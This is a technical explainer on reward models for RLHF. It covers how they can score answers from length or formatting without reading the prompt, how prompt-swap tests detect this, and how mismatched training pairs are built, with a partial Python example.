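# Mismatched prompt-response pairs in reward model training

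## How a reward model can pick the right answer without using the prompt

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to steer language models toward answers people prefer, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A mismatched prompt-response pair is a training example for a reward model in which at least one of the competing answers belongs to a different prompt. Developers add these examples because a reward model can do well on ordinary training data by judging an answer only on its length, bold type or opening phrase, without using the prompt.

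### Preference data, reward models and what the scores are for

Reward models learn from preference data, in which each record holds a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets that label the winner in different ways. In the first, human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. In the second, the Stack Exchange answer with more upvotes wins. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under an added instruction to be unhelpful loses. In all three datasets, the two answers respond to the same prompt.

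The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the text of prompt and answer into one number, $r(x,y)$. Training ties that number to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that the first answer wins 88% of the time. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the dataset:

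$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair whose two responses get the same score has a loss of 0.69, and a pair whose preferred response scores 2 points higher has a loss of 0.13. The loss depends only on these differences in score.

A pairwise ranking model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B", instead of scoring each answer separately. The probability it gives to "A" serves as the preference probability. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao et al., 2023) compares the two designs, and ranks $m$ candidates with the pairwise model in a tournament of $m-1$ calls. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) uses a pairwise model for its method, which is central to this subject, because such a model can represent everything a Bradley-Terry model can, and more. It also swaps the order of the two answers at random during training so that the model can't learn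 to favour a position.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling $n$ answers, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes this as a mild form of optimisation that needs no further training. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself (the "policy") so that its answers score higher on average, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), trains the policy $\pi$ directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ as the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. Developers often still use reward models to pick the preferred and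 rejected answers that DPO trains on. The argument below also applies to DPO itself, because DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a different formula for the reward.

### Where the prompt drops out

It helps to take the score apart into three pieces:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y)$$

The prompt offset $a(x)$ is the same for every answer to $x$. The prompt-free reward $b(y)$ is the same for a given answer $y$, whatever the prompt. The prompt-related reward $m(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and answer together, so only this term can capture whether $y$ answers $x$.

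The split needs a convention, because otherwise all of $b$ could be moved into $m$. The simplest is to require that $m$ average to zero over prompts for each answer, and over answers for each prompt. The terms "prompt-free" and "prompt-related" come from Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, who use two pieces and a subtler rule. They set the prompt-free gap between two answers so that the remaining gap, passed through $\sigma$ and averaged over the prompts that might have produced those answers, equals one half. They argue that a plain average of the scores can misstate what the model prefers in the answers alone. Either convention works for what follows.

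Subtract the loser's score from the winner's:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[b(y_w) - b(y_l)\big] + \big[m(x,y_w) - m(x,y_l)\big]$$

The offset $a(x)$ has cancelled, so training does not constrain it. This is mostly harmless, because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning the offset adds the same amount to every answer to that prompt. The offset therefore does not change which answers either method favors, but it does make raw scores for different prompts incomparable.

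The prompt-free part does not cancel, and it can separate winners from losers by itself. Suppose that every answer in the dataset occurs once, each winner has $b = 3$, each loser has $b = -3$, and $m$ is zero everywhere. Every gap is then 6 and the loss is about 0.002, even though the prompt has no effect on the reward. No record in the dataset contradicts this solution, because each pair of answers normally appears under only one prompt. Mao and colleagues also argue that the space of possible answers is so much larger than any dataset that different records hold different pairs, so widening each pair's gap is enough to reduce the loss.

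A dataset can instead contain the same two answers twice, under prompts that reverse which answer is better. If $d$ is the prompt-free gap between the answers and the prompt-dependent gap $m$ is zero, the total loss on the two records is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. This sum is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals 1.39, the loss from a 50/50 guess on each record, so the model can reduce it further only through a nonzero $m$.

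A real network will seldom memorise a table of good and bad answers. It picks up features that many winners share, and the easy features tend to come first. The push that a pair exerts on the model during training is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and less than 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. So if a cheap feature has already separated a pair, little signal is left over for learning whether the answer fits the prompt. A feature of the answers alone that predicts the label in this way is an artifact. (Not everything in $b$ is an artifact. Garbled prose is bad under any prompt, and a longer answer is sometimes longer because it has more in it.)

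Liu and colleagues give the standard example. Suppose the winning answer is the longer one in 80% of a dataset's pairs. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If, for simplicity, the two answers in every pair differ in length by the same amount, a reward proportional to length gives every pair a reward gap of the same size, positive in 80% of pairs and negative in the rest. A gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, at which $\sigma$ equals 0.8, minimizes the average loss, reducing it from 0.69 to 0.50. Best-of-n with this reward model returns the longest of the $n$ answers, whatever the prompt.

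Eighty percent is a stronger lean than people find in real preference data, at least for length. In Liu and colleagues' own training data, a mixture of 700,000 pairs, about 60% of winners are longer. Always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time on the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues. A recent audit in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) found that the shorter answer wins in 40.3% of about 155,000 human comparisons, so the longer one wins in just under 60%. These leans are modest, but trained reward models are not always much more accurate than the length rule. On the first of their datasets, Singhal and colleagues' ordinary reward model was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the length rule. Length is also just the easiest artifact to count. Liu and colleagues list bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock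 openings such as "Sure, here is the response:", and a model can combine several weak cues.

### Why held-out accuracy does not show it

The usual check on a reward model is to hold out some of the preference data before training and measure how often the model picks the winner there. The training and held-out pairs are random draws from the same collection, so if the winner is longer in 80% of the training pairs, it is longer in about 80% of the held-out pairs too. A model that only counts tokens and picks the longer answer therefore scores about 80% again. A model that reads the prompt carefully but gets a fifth of the pairs wrong would also score 80%, so the score can't be used to tell the two models apart. Every held-out pair also appears under the prompt its answers were written for, so no pair requires the model to read the prompt.

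Splitting the test set can reveal whether a reward model relies on a shortcut such as length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs whose winner is longer and pairs whose winner is shorter. A model that always prefers the longer response gets 100% of the first group right and none of the second. This works well for length, but it works only for artifacts that somebody has already thought of and can measure. Liu and colleagues' main complaint about earlier fixes is that many artifacts are neither known in advance nor measurable.

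They also prove a small result about the limiting case, where true quality and some artifact are perfectly correlated in the data, so that one is a linear function of the other. A model that puts all its weight on quality and a model that puts some of it on the artifact then make identical predictions on every pair, and no amount of similar data can distinguish them. Real correlations are weaker, so the proof shows that the problem can be impossible to fix with more of the same data, not that it usually is. Consistent with the argument, the reward gaps in one well-regarded reward model stayed centred near their original values after Mao and colleagues swapped in unrelated prompts.

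The problem can be fixed by adding the missing comparisons to the training data. For example, the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" might have its own answer of two plain sentences about cold water and blotting. That answer is paired with a long, well-formatted three-day itinerary for Lisbon, taken from another record (the donor), and the stain advice is labeled the winner. Under the donor's prompt, which asked for a trip plan, the itinerary would beat the stain advice. Formatting and length therefore favor the right answer for one prompt and the wrong answer for the other, so a model has to use the prompt to get both right. Liu and colleagues call the reward model they train this way a robust reward model, or RRM. Besides these non-contextual pairs, they add neutral pairs, in which both answers come from other records and the label is a tie.

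### The same fault in older fields

The same problem appeared in other parts of machine learning well before it appeared in reward models. The best-documented case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it got 52 to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

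The workers' writing habits made the labels predictable without the premise. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "not". To state something implied, they changed "dog" to "animal", and to write something merely possible, they added a purpose, which also made the sentence longer. Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the premise-blind classifier had labeled each item correctly. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. It therefore used the premise to some degree, but its overall score overstated its ability. Removing the easy items can introduce new clues. For example, if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction.

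Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets and beat the majority-class baseline on six. On one of those six, their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It did not beat the baseline on the other four, so the flaw is common but not inevitable. The paper also cites an earlier case, the Story Cloze task, where a system has to choose the right ending for a four-sentence story. Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best score at the time from the writing style of the endings, without using the story. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds that classifiers without the premise also do well on hypotheses written by language models.

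*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) introduced mismatched pairs to this field as a remedy for models that ignore the premise. In its toy example, a premise implies a hypothesis if the two begin with the same letter, but in the training set every implied hypothesis also ends in an extra "c". A standard model learned to rely on the "c" and failed on a test set without it. One of the paper's two remedies swaps in random premises during training and penalises the model for whatever it can still predict about the label. With strong enough settings, this solved the toy problem perfectly. In twelve transfer tests on real datasets, accuracy rose on five, by 31 points in one case, and fell on seven. The method always lowered accuracy on SNLI itself.

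Research on dialogue had used wrong pairings earlier, and for a more practical reason: transcripts contain only real replies, so a model that is to recognise bad ones needs some from somewhere. For the test set of *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015), Lowe and colleagues matched each conversation with its actual next message and with a false one drawn at random from elsewhere. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a scorer of replies on the same principle. For a query $q$ with true reply $r$ and random reply $r^-$, they minimised

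$$\max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q,r) + s(q,r^-)\}$$

which stops pushing once the true reply outscores the random one by a margin $\Delta$. Apart from the hard cut-off, this is the Bradley-Terry loss on a non-contextual pair. The scorer used no human ratings in training, yet its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.43 and 0.41 on two dialogue systems, when the average correlation between one human and another was 0.49 and 0.47.

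*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that training on random replies as negatives does not reliably teach a scorer to reject irrelevant replies that share words with the conversation. Annotators judged 95% of 500 random replies irrelevant, so the automatic labels were mostly correct. The best scorer told real replies from random ones 88% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to 67% when people wrote irrelevant replies that reused words from the conversation, such as "Push up the window and look out for a minute" in a chat about push-ups. Training on both kinds of negative raised accuracy to 93% on the replies that reused words, with no loss on the random ones.

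The closest parallel to the three-part split comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. When the images are supposed to illustrate a caption, the discriminator must judge both whether the image looks real, which is a kind of $b$, and whether it matches the caption, which is $m$. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, observed that early in training the discriminator "ignores the conditioning information", because the first generated images are so poor that it can reject them on realism alone. Standard training also never presents a real image with the wrong caption. Reed and colleagues added such pairs, matching real photographs of birds and flowers with captions from other images, and trained the discriminator to score them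 as fake.

By 2023, researchers had applied the idea to reward models. To try to reduce the influence of answer length, Singhal and colleagues added training pairs that label a prompt's own rejected answer as better than a preferred answer drawn at random from another prompt.

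## Testing whether a reward model uses the prompt

Held-out accuracy cannot show whether a reward model uses the prompt, so researchers score the same answers again under a prompt from another record. In the gap test, they check whether the difference in reward between the two answers changes. In the level test, they check whether a single answer's score falls.

These checks measure different quantities. Let $x$ be the answers' own prompt and $x'$ the wrong one, and split each score into $a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y)$ as before. The change in the gap is

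$$\big[m(x,y_w) - m(x,y_l)\big] - \big[m(x',y_w) - m(x',y_l)\big]$$

and the fall in one answer's score is

$$\big[a(x) - a(x')\big] + \big[m(x,y) - m(x',y)\big]$$

The prompt-free reward $b$ cancels in both the gap test and the level test. The gap test then measures how much better the winner fits the prompt than the loser does. The level test measures how well a single answer fits the prompt, plus the difference between two prompt offsets. If both answers fit their prompt equally well, the level test includes that shared fit in full, but it cancels in the gap test.

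### Moving a pair of answers to another prompt

Mao and colleagues ran the gap test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model with eight billion parameters. They took pairs from two of its training datasets and computed each reward gap under the pair's own prompt, then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on the original gaps, so on average the model scored the winning answer above the losing one by about as much when the prompt was unrelated to either.

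Even when the gaps under wrong prompts are centred on the gap under the right prompt, individual gaps can vary a lot. A pair with a gap of 2 under its own prompt might have gaps of 5, 2 and −1 under three wrong prompts. The prompt affects those scores, but the winner's lead under the right prompt is no larger than its average lead under the wrong ones.

Mao and colleagues split each pair's reward gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part, $d$, is the value at which $\sigma(\text{gap} - d)$ averages one half over prompts. Suppose the gap is 2 under the pair's own prompt and 1, 0 and −1 under three others, all weighted equally. Then $d$ is 0.5, and the other 1.5 points of the original gap are prompt-related. If all four gaps were 2, $d$ would be 2 and the prompt-related part would be 0.

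The method averages probabilities because averages of raw scores can be misleading. In the paper's example, one answer scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest, while a second answer scores zero under that 0.1% and one under the rest. The first answer's average score is 1,000 and the second's is 0.999, yet the second answer scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, a prompt should count in proportion to how likely it was to produce these two answers. Nobody can compute that likelihood for most datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. If the pair's own prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free by definition. A prompt-free gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weight used.

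The QRM result is suggestive but narrow evidence about reward models in general, because it covers only one model, tested on pairs it had already seen in training. A network can partly memorise which answers won and score them without using the prompt, so the same model might depend more on the prompt for unfamiliar pairs.

### Moving one answer to another prompt

The level test has a much broader set of results. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies reward models as tools for selecting training data and includes prompt swaps as a diagnostic. Its main test set is the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two human-rated answers each. Its six core models have seven to eight billion parameters, and three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on numerical ratings.

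They scored every answer under its own prompt and under four other random prompts. The mismatch margin is the average drop in score under the wrong prompts, in standard deviations of the original scores. They also counted how often an answer scored higher under its own prompt than under all four wrong ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The table shows these results and the margins for wrong prompts that are closer to the original.

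| Reward model | Margin, four random prompts | Own prompt beats all four | Margin, four most similar prompts | Margin, three related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 3.04 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 3.31 | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| URM-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 3.12 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 2.93 | 1.77 |

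Five of the six models score an answer more than three standard deviations lower when it is paired with a random prompt. A drop that large puts a typical answer below almost every correctly matched one. Tulu-3 shows a smaller drop, but it still usually scores an answer higher with the right prompt. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion parameters had a margin of 2.77 and matched 99% of answers to their own prompts.

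The pattern held when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested 13 scorers on HelpSteer, an older dataset. Three of the scorers were general language models asked to rate answers from 1 to 5. Across the scorers, margins ranged from 1.19 to 3.95, and 86 to 99% of answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four wrong ones. None of these models is close to the extreme case in which $m$ is zero everywhere.

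Reward models can mostly reject wrong prompts from a dataset easily. Substituting the most similar prompts, chosen by comparing sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), lowered the score nearly as much as substituting random ones. There were only 519 prompts to choose from, so the closest match was often not very similar. For a harder test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write three related prompts that asked for something else. Margins shrank for five models, to between 1.77 and 2.55, and stayed the same for Tulu-3.

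A further test used a smaller set of 170 to 199 prompts per variant. When the replacement asked only part of the original question, the margin was just 0.70 to 1.29, and the original prompt scored higher for 69 to 79% of answers. When the replacement asked the original question and more, the margin was 0.67 to 1.19. Small falls are reasonable here, since a good answer to a whole question often answers part of it too. Three rewordings of the original prompt, which should make no difference, moved scores up or down by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.

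In a joint analysis of the scores, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted one term for the answer, one for the prompt and one for whether the two belong together. The term for belonging together was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the size of the answer term. Replacing one wrong prompt with another changed an answer's score about as much as replacing one answer with another.

However, a larger margin does not make a reward model better. In a test where nine scorers each selected the best 30% of answers from a pool, the scorer with the largest margin chose answers that people had rated slightly lower than the best scorer's choices. The margin can also differ between two outputs of the same network. The table uses ArmoRM's separate helpfulness output, but ArmoRM's combined score has a margin of only 2.3.

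### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a reward model gives the winner 5 points and the loser 3, but gives them 2 and 0 under an unrelated prompt. The level test shows a large drop for each answer, and every answer scores best under its own prompt. But the reward gap is 2 under both prompts.

A model like this could add 3 points to any answer on the right subject and otherwise reward only length. Nearly all answers in ordinary preference data are on the right subject, so both answers in a pair get the topic bonus and it cancels. Best-of-n with such a model would return the longest on-topic answer. The model would pass the level test almost perfectly and still have the fault that mismatched pairs are meant to fix.

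Conversely, a wrong prompt can eliminate the gap between the winner's and loser's scores without changing their average, for example by lowering the winner from 5 to 4 and raising the loser from 3 to 4. A model that rewards whichever format the prompt requests could behave this way if it doesn't penalize off-topic responses.

The Bradley-Terry loss does not directly encourage a model to learn a topic bonus, because the bonus cancels within a pair. The large margins in released models must therefore have another source. Some rejected answers fail to address their prompt, and training on those could create a general penalty for mismatch. The underlying language model may also represent whether a reply follows from a question before reward training begins. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the mathematics of the loss does not predict the margin in either direction.

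The QRM result and the large margins in *Poolwise* are therefore compatible, at least in principle. Running both tests on the same models would be more informative, and the *Poolwise* data allow a rough version of this. For answers to the same HelpSteer prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the slope of the score against the human rating, with each in standard deviations. They then repeated the measurement under other prompts. If a wrong prompt did not change any of the score gaps between answers, the slope would stay the same. In the two replacement conditions below, all the answers to a prompt get the same replacements, so prompt offsets cancel as they do in the gap test.

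| Reward model | Mismatch margin, random prompts | Slope, own prompt | Slope, fixed instruction | Slope, four most similar wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| URM-8B | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

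The slopes fell by at least half in every model, and in three models the better-rated answers scored slightly lower than their rivals under a similar wrong prompt. A change in the overall spread of the scores might explain some of the shrinkage, but it cannot turn a positive slope negative. On HelpSteer2, the slope under random prompts fell to 0.14 or less in five models. In Tulu-3 it fell from 0.30 to 0.23, the closest result of the six to what Mao and colleagues saw in QRM.

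These slopes measure reward gaps indirectly. They capture only the part of a gap that tracks human ratings, so they could miss a preference for length or bold type that is unrelated to the ratings and persists after the swap. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers alone determine most reward gaps in current models. The QRM result may differ because of the model or because of the data, since the QRM pairs came from that model's own training sets. The table also contains weak evidence of a memory effect, though six models are too few to establish one. ArmoRM and DPA, whose documentation lists HelpSteer among their training data, keep the largest slopes under the wrong prompts.

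### What the gap should be under an unrelated prompt

The right target for the gap test is not obvious. Take two itineraries for Lisbon, one accurate and one that sends the reader to a museum that closed years ago. Neither helps answer a question about getting red wine out of wool, so a tie seems right and the ideal gap would be zero. Liu and colleagues assume this in their neutral pairs, where they label two borrowed answers a tie. Mao and colleagues likewise treat a small prompt-free gap as the ideal.

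For some pairs, though, the gap should not be zero. If one of the itineraries were garbled, or contained instructions for hurting someone, it would be the worse answer to any question. A gap that survives the swap may therefore reflect a legitimate part of the prompt-free reward. The better answer to the original prompt may also deserve the lower score after the swap. A long, careful reply to the wrong question wastes more of the reader's time than a short one, and it may be further from any plausible reading of the new prompt. This might be why some of the slopes above turn negative.

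Human ratings of answers under wrong prompts would settle how large the gap between the scores of better and worse answers should be, but neither Mao and colleagues nor Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected any. Without them, a gap that only partly shrinks under a wrong prompt is hard to judge. A gap that keeps its full size is clearer evidence that the model isn't using the prompt. It should shrink at least somewhat, because much of what makes one answer better than another doesn't matter under an unrelated prompt, such as following the original instructions or getting the requested facts right.

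A prompt that reverses the preference avoids most of the ambiguity. Mao and colleagues made such prompts for a training experiment by adding a sentence to the original prompt. When the preferred answer was the longer one, they added "Give a response that is as short as possible" and switched the label. If the same edit is used as a test, the reward gap should change sign. The switched label can still be wrong. If the shorter answer is false, many people would still choose the longer one, so it makes sense to use pairs in which both answers are acceptable.

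### Removing the question instead of replacing it

Another way to test for prompt use is to remove the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this for reward models that score worked solutions to problems. Truncating the question barely changed the scores or the ranking of the solutions. Even with no question, a well-structured solution kept its high score. But shuffling the question or altering its numbers changed the scores significantly.

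The altered-number result shows that these models don't ignore the prompt, although the truncation result alone could suggest that they do. The paper's interpretation is that the models evaluate whether all the text they are given is consistent. A worked solution usually restates the quantities in the problem, so removing the question takes away little information and creates no conflict. Changing 12 apples to 15 in the question creates a conflict with every later line.

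Removing the prompt tests whether the reward model needs information that only the prompt contains, while replacing it tests whether a contradiction between prompt and answer lowers the score. A model that only checked for contradictions would do well in the level test but would not lower the score when the question was missing. It could also give full marks to a self-consistent solution to the wrong problem, as long as the prompt was too vague to contradict it.

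The effect of removing the prompt probably depends on the kind of answer, since a page of algebra reveals most of its question but an answer such as "Yes, about two weeks" means little without one. The fixed instruction in the second table is effectively a removal test, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every question with the same uninformative line, such as "Please respond." On their open-ended prompts, this flattened or reversed the relation between scores and ratings. The models' scores also became a poor guide to which prompts had received good answers. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a model's average score and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

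Multi-turn conversations allow a partial version of the same test. For 163 multi-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message and scored the final answer again. Across 17 models, scores moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. This is several times the effect of a paraphrase but, in most models, well below the effect of a random prompt. Earlier turns evidently affect the score, but the test does not show whether they affect it correctly, because the average treats increases and decreases the same.

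Another test is to measure how much of a reward model's score can be predicted from the answer alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained simple predictors on sentence embeddings and text features of the HelpSteer2 answers, without the prompts, an approach similar to hypothesis-only classifiers in natural language inference. On answers to held-out prompts, the predictors accounted for 7 to 35% of the variance in the reward models' scores. A stronger predictor might account for more. However, an answer often reveals what the question was, so predicting scores without the prompt does not prove that the reward model ignored the prompt.

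In any removal test, the score may change only because an empty or generic prompt followed by a detailed answer is unlike almost anything in the reward model's training data. A swapped prompt at least looks like a real one, so removal works best as a supplement to swap tests.

### A protocol for both tests

The same set of scores can serve both tests if the two answers in a record get the same wrong prompts. *Poolwise* drew random prompts separately for each answer, which works for the level test but leaves prompt offsets in any comparison between the two answers. Using the same prompts for both answers removes these offsets from the comparison without extra computation.

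A few hundred held-out records are enough. With 519 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski obtained 95% intervals of about 0.08 standard deviations on either side of a typical margin. They computed these by resampling whole prompts, which is correct because two answers to the same prompt are not independent. The records should also be absent from the reward model's training data, given the doubt about the QRM result.

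Four random donors per record suffice for a first look. Using three changed the match accuracy by about one percentage point or less for the larger models, although chance rises from 20 to 25%, so studies with different numbers of donors need to state the chance level. Random donors should come with several other conditions:

- four donors within 10% of the original prompt's length
- the four most similar prompts in the dataset, leaving out those from the same conversation
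- three newly written prompts on the same subject that ask for something else
- three paraphrases
- one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond."

Including the original prompt, each answer gets 20 scores, or about 21,000 in total for a dataset the size of HelpSteer2's validation set. The paraphrases show how much scores change when only the wording of the prompt changes. The related tasks are the most useful for distinguishing models whose scores depend on the request from models whose scores depend only on the subject. If time is short, the similar prompts can be dropped first, unless the dataset is large enough to contain close matches.

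Length-matched donor prompts help separate the effect of poor fit from the effect of prompt length. Among single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, every released model gave lower average scores to answers on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed. Swapping a short prompt for a long one could therefore lower a score for reasons unrelated to fit. However, matching for length changed the core models' margins by no more than 0.03.

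Length is one visible cause of prompt offsets, which are a more general problem. Bradley-Terry training leaves the offset $a(x)$ unconstrained, so a drop of 3 points might mean that the answer fits badly, or only that the wrong prompt has a low offset. If every prompt is equally likely to serve as a donor, the offsets average out of the mean margin, but they still add noise to the result for each answer and inflate the standard deviation used as the unit. Measuring the margin against the spread of scores *within* prompts avoids this inflation. On this measure, using the published variance shares, the core models' margins range from about 1.8 for Tulu-3 to about 5.2 for ArmoRM, so the choice of unit does not fully explain Tulu-3's low margin.

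One of two direct ways to deal with offsets is to replace every answer with the same polite, empty reply and rerun the level test, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did. Any advantage the original prompt still has must come from the prompt alone. Against random donors, the original prompt won 19 to 21% of the time, as expected by chance. Against related tasks, it won far more often than the 25% expected by chance in two models, 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for Skywork-Llama, so part of their related-task margins has nothing to do with the answers. This may be because the related prompts were machine-written and most of the originals were not.

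The other way is to use two records at once and score both answers under both prompts:

$$r(x,y) + r(x',y') - r(x,y') - r(x',y)$$

Every prompt and every answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $a$ and $b$ cancel and only the prompt-related reward is left. With the stain advice and the Lisbon itinerary, this tests whether the two correct pairings together score higher than the two crossed ones. Like the level test, it doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish a good itinerary from a bad one.

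The format of the input can matter more than any of these choices. Reward models typically compute their score from the last token of the text, and for many of them that token is a special marker that ends the answer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this marker out, the random-prompt margin fell by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five core models that use one. URM's margin fell from 3.25 to 0.28, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have concluded that it ignores the prompt. Removing the marker at the start of the text changed margins by at most 0.12. Reproducing a model's published benchmark score before swapping any prompts will catch most formatting mistakes. Long donor prompts also need a check, because if the input exceeds the model's limit, the software may cut off the end of the answer.

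A pairwise ranking model does not score single answers, so only the gap test applies. Its output can also depend on which answer comes first, which is partly why Mao and colleagues left such models out of their analysis. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds would remove a constant bias toward one position. Mao and colleagues also left out the implicit rewards of DPO models, which depend on the ratio of an answer's probabilities under two language models. This ratio can become very unstable when the answer does not belong to the prompt.

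Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical procedure in *Reward Auditor* that can be used for the gap test. They compute the preference probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$ for each pair before and after a change to the input, and take the difference. The effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To test whether chance could explain the effect, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the result is at least as large. They report a weakness only if the effect is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance chosen in advance, and they correct for the number of changes tested.

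Zang and colleagues designed this measure for changes such as typing errors, which shouldn't affect the preference, so it works for the paraphrases without modification. When the prompt is wrong, however, a good reward model should lose confidence. Preference probabilities near 100% also change little even when the reward gap changes a lot. If the gap falls from 6 to 3, the probability only falls from 99.8% to 95.3%, so the results should include the raw gaps too.

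## Building the mismatched pairs and training on them

Liu and colleagues make every mismatched pair from preference data that a developer already has, so their method needs no new answers and no new human judgements. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the original pairs.
2. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each record gets two donors.
3. Pair up the record's own answers and the donors' answers under the record's prompt, and label each pair by a fixed rule.
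4. Score a random half of the new pairs with the ordinary reward model, and discard those whose labels it already predicts closely.
5. Merge the remaining pairs with the original data and train a second reward model with the same settings.

### Two shuffles and fourteen new pairs

Each record $i$ has two donors, $j$ and $k$. Donor $j$ is the record at $i$'s position in a shuffled copy of the dataset, and donor $k$ is the record at that position in a second shuffled copy.

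The three records hold three prompts and six answers. The answers form 15 unordered pairs, and each pair could go under any of the three prompts, giving $3 \times 15 = 45$ possible triplets of a prompt and two answers. Liu and colleagues keep only the 15 that use prompt $i$. This loses no type of comparison, because each of $j$ and $k$ is also used as the current record, with its own donors.

One of the 15 pairs is the original. The $2 \times 4 = 8$ non-contextual pairs each combine one of the record's own answers with a borrowed one, and the $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ neutral pairs each combine two borrowed answers. Each record therefore gains 14 new pairs, so a dataset of 700,000 records gains 9.8 million.

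In Python, the construction takes about a dozen lines. The last item in each output is the target probability that the first answer wins.

```python
import random
from itertools import combinations, product

def mismatched_pairs(records, seed=0):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    first, second = records[:], records[:]
    rng.shuffle(first)
    rng.shuffle(second)
    for i, j, k in zip(records, first, second):
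        if len({i["prompt"], j["prompt"], k["prompt"]}) < 3:
            continue  # two of the three records share a prompt
        own = [i["chosen"], i["rejected"]]
        borrowed = [j["chosen"], j["rejected"],
                    k["chosen"], k["rejected"]]
        for a, b in product(own, borrowed):
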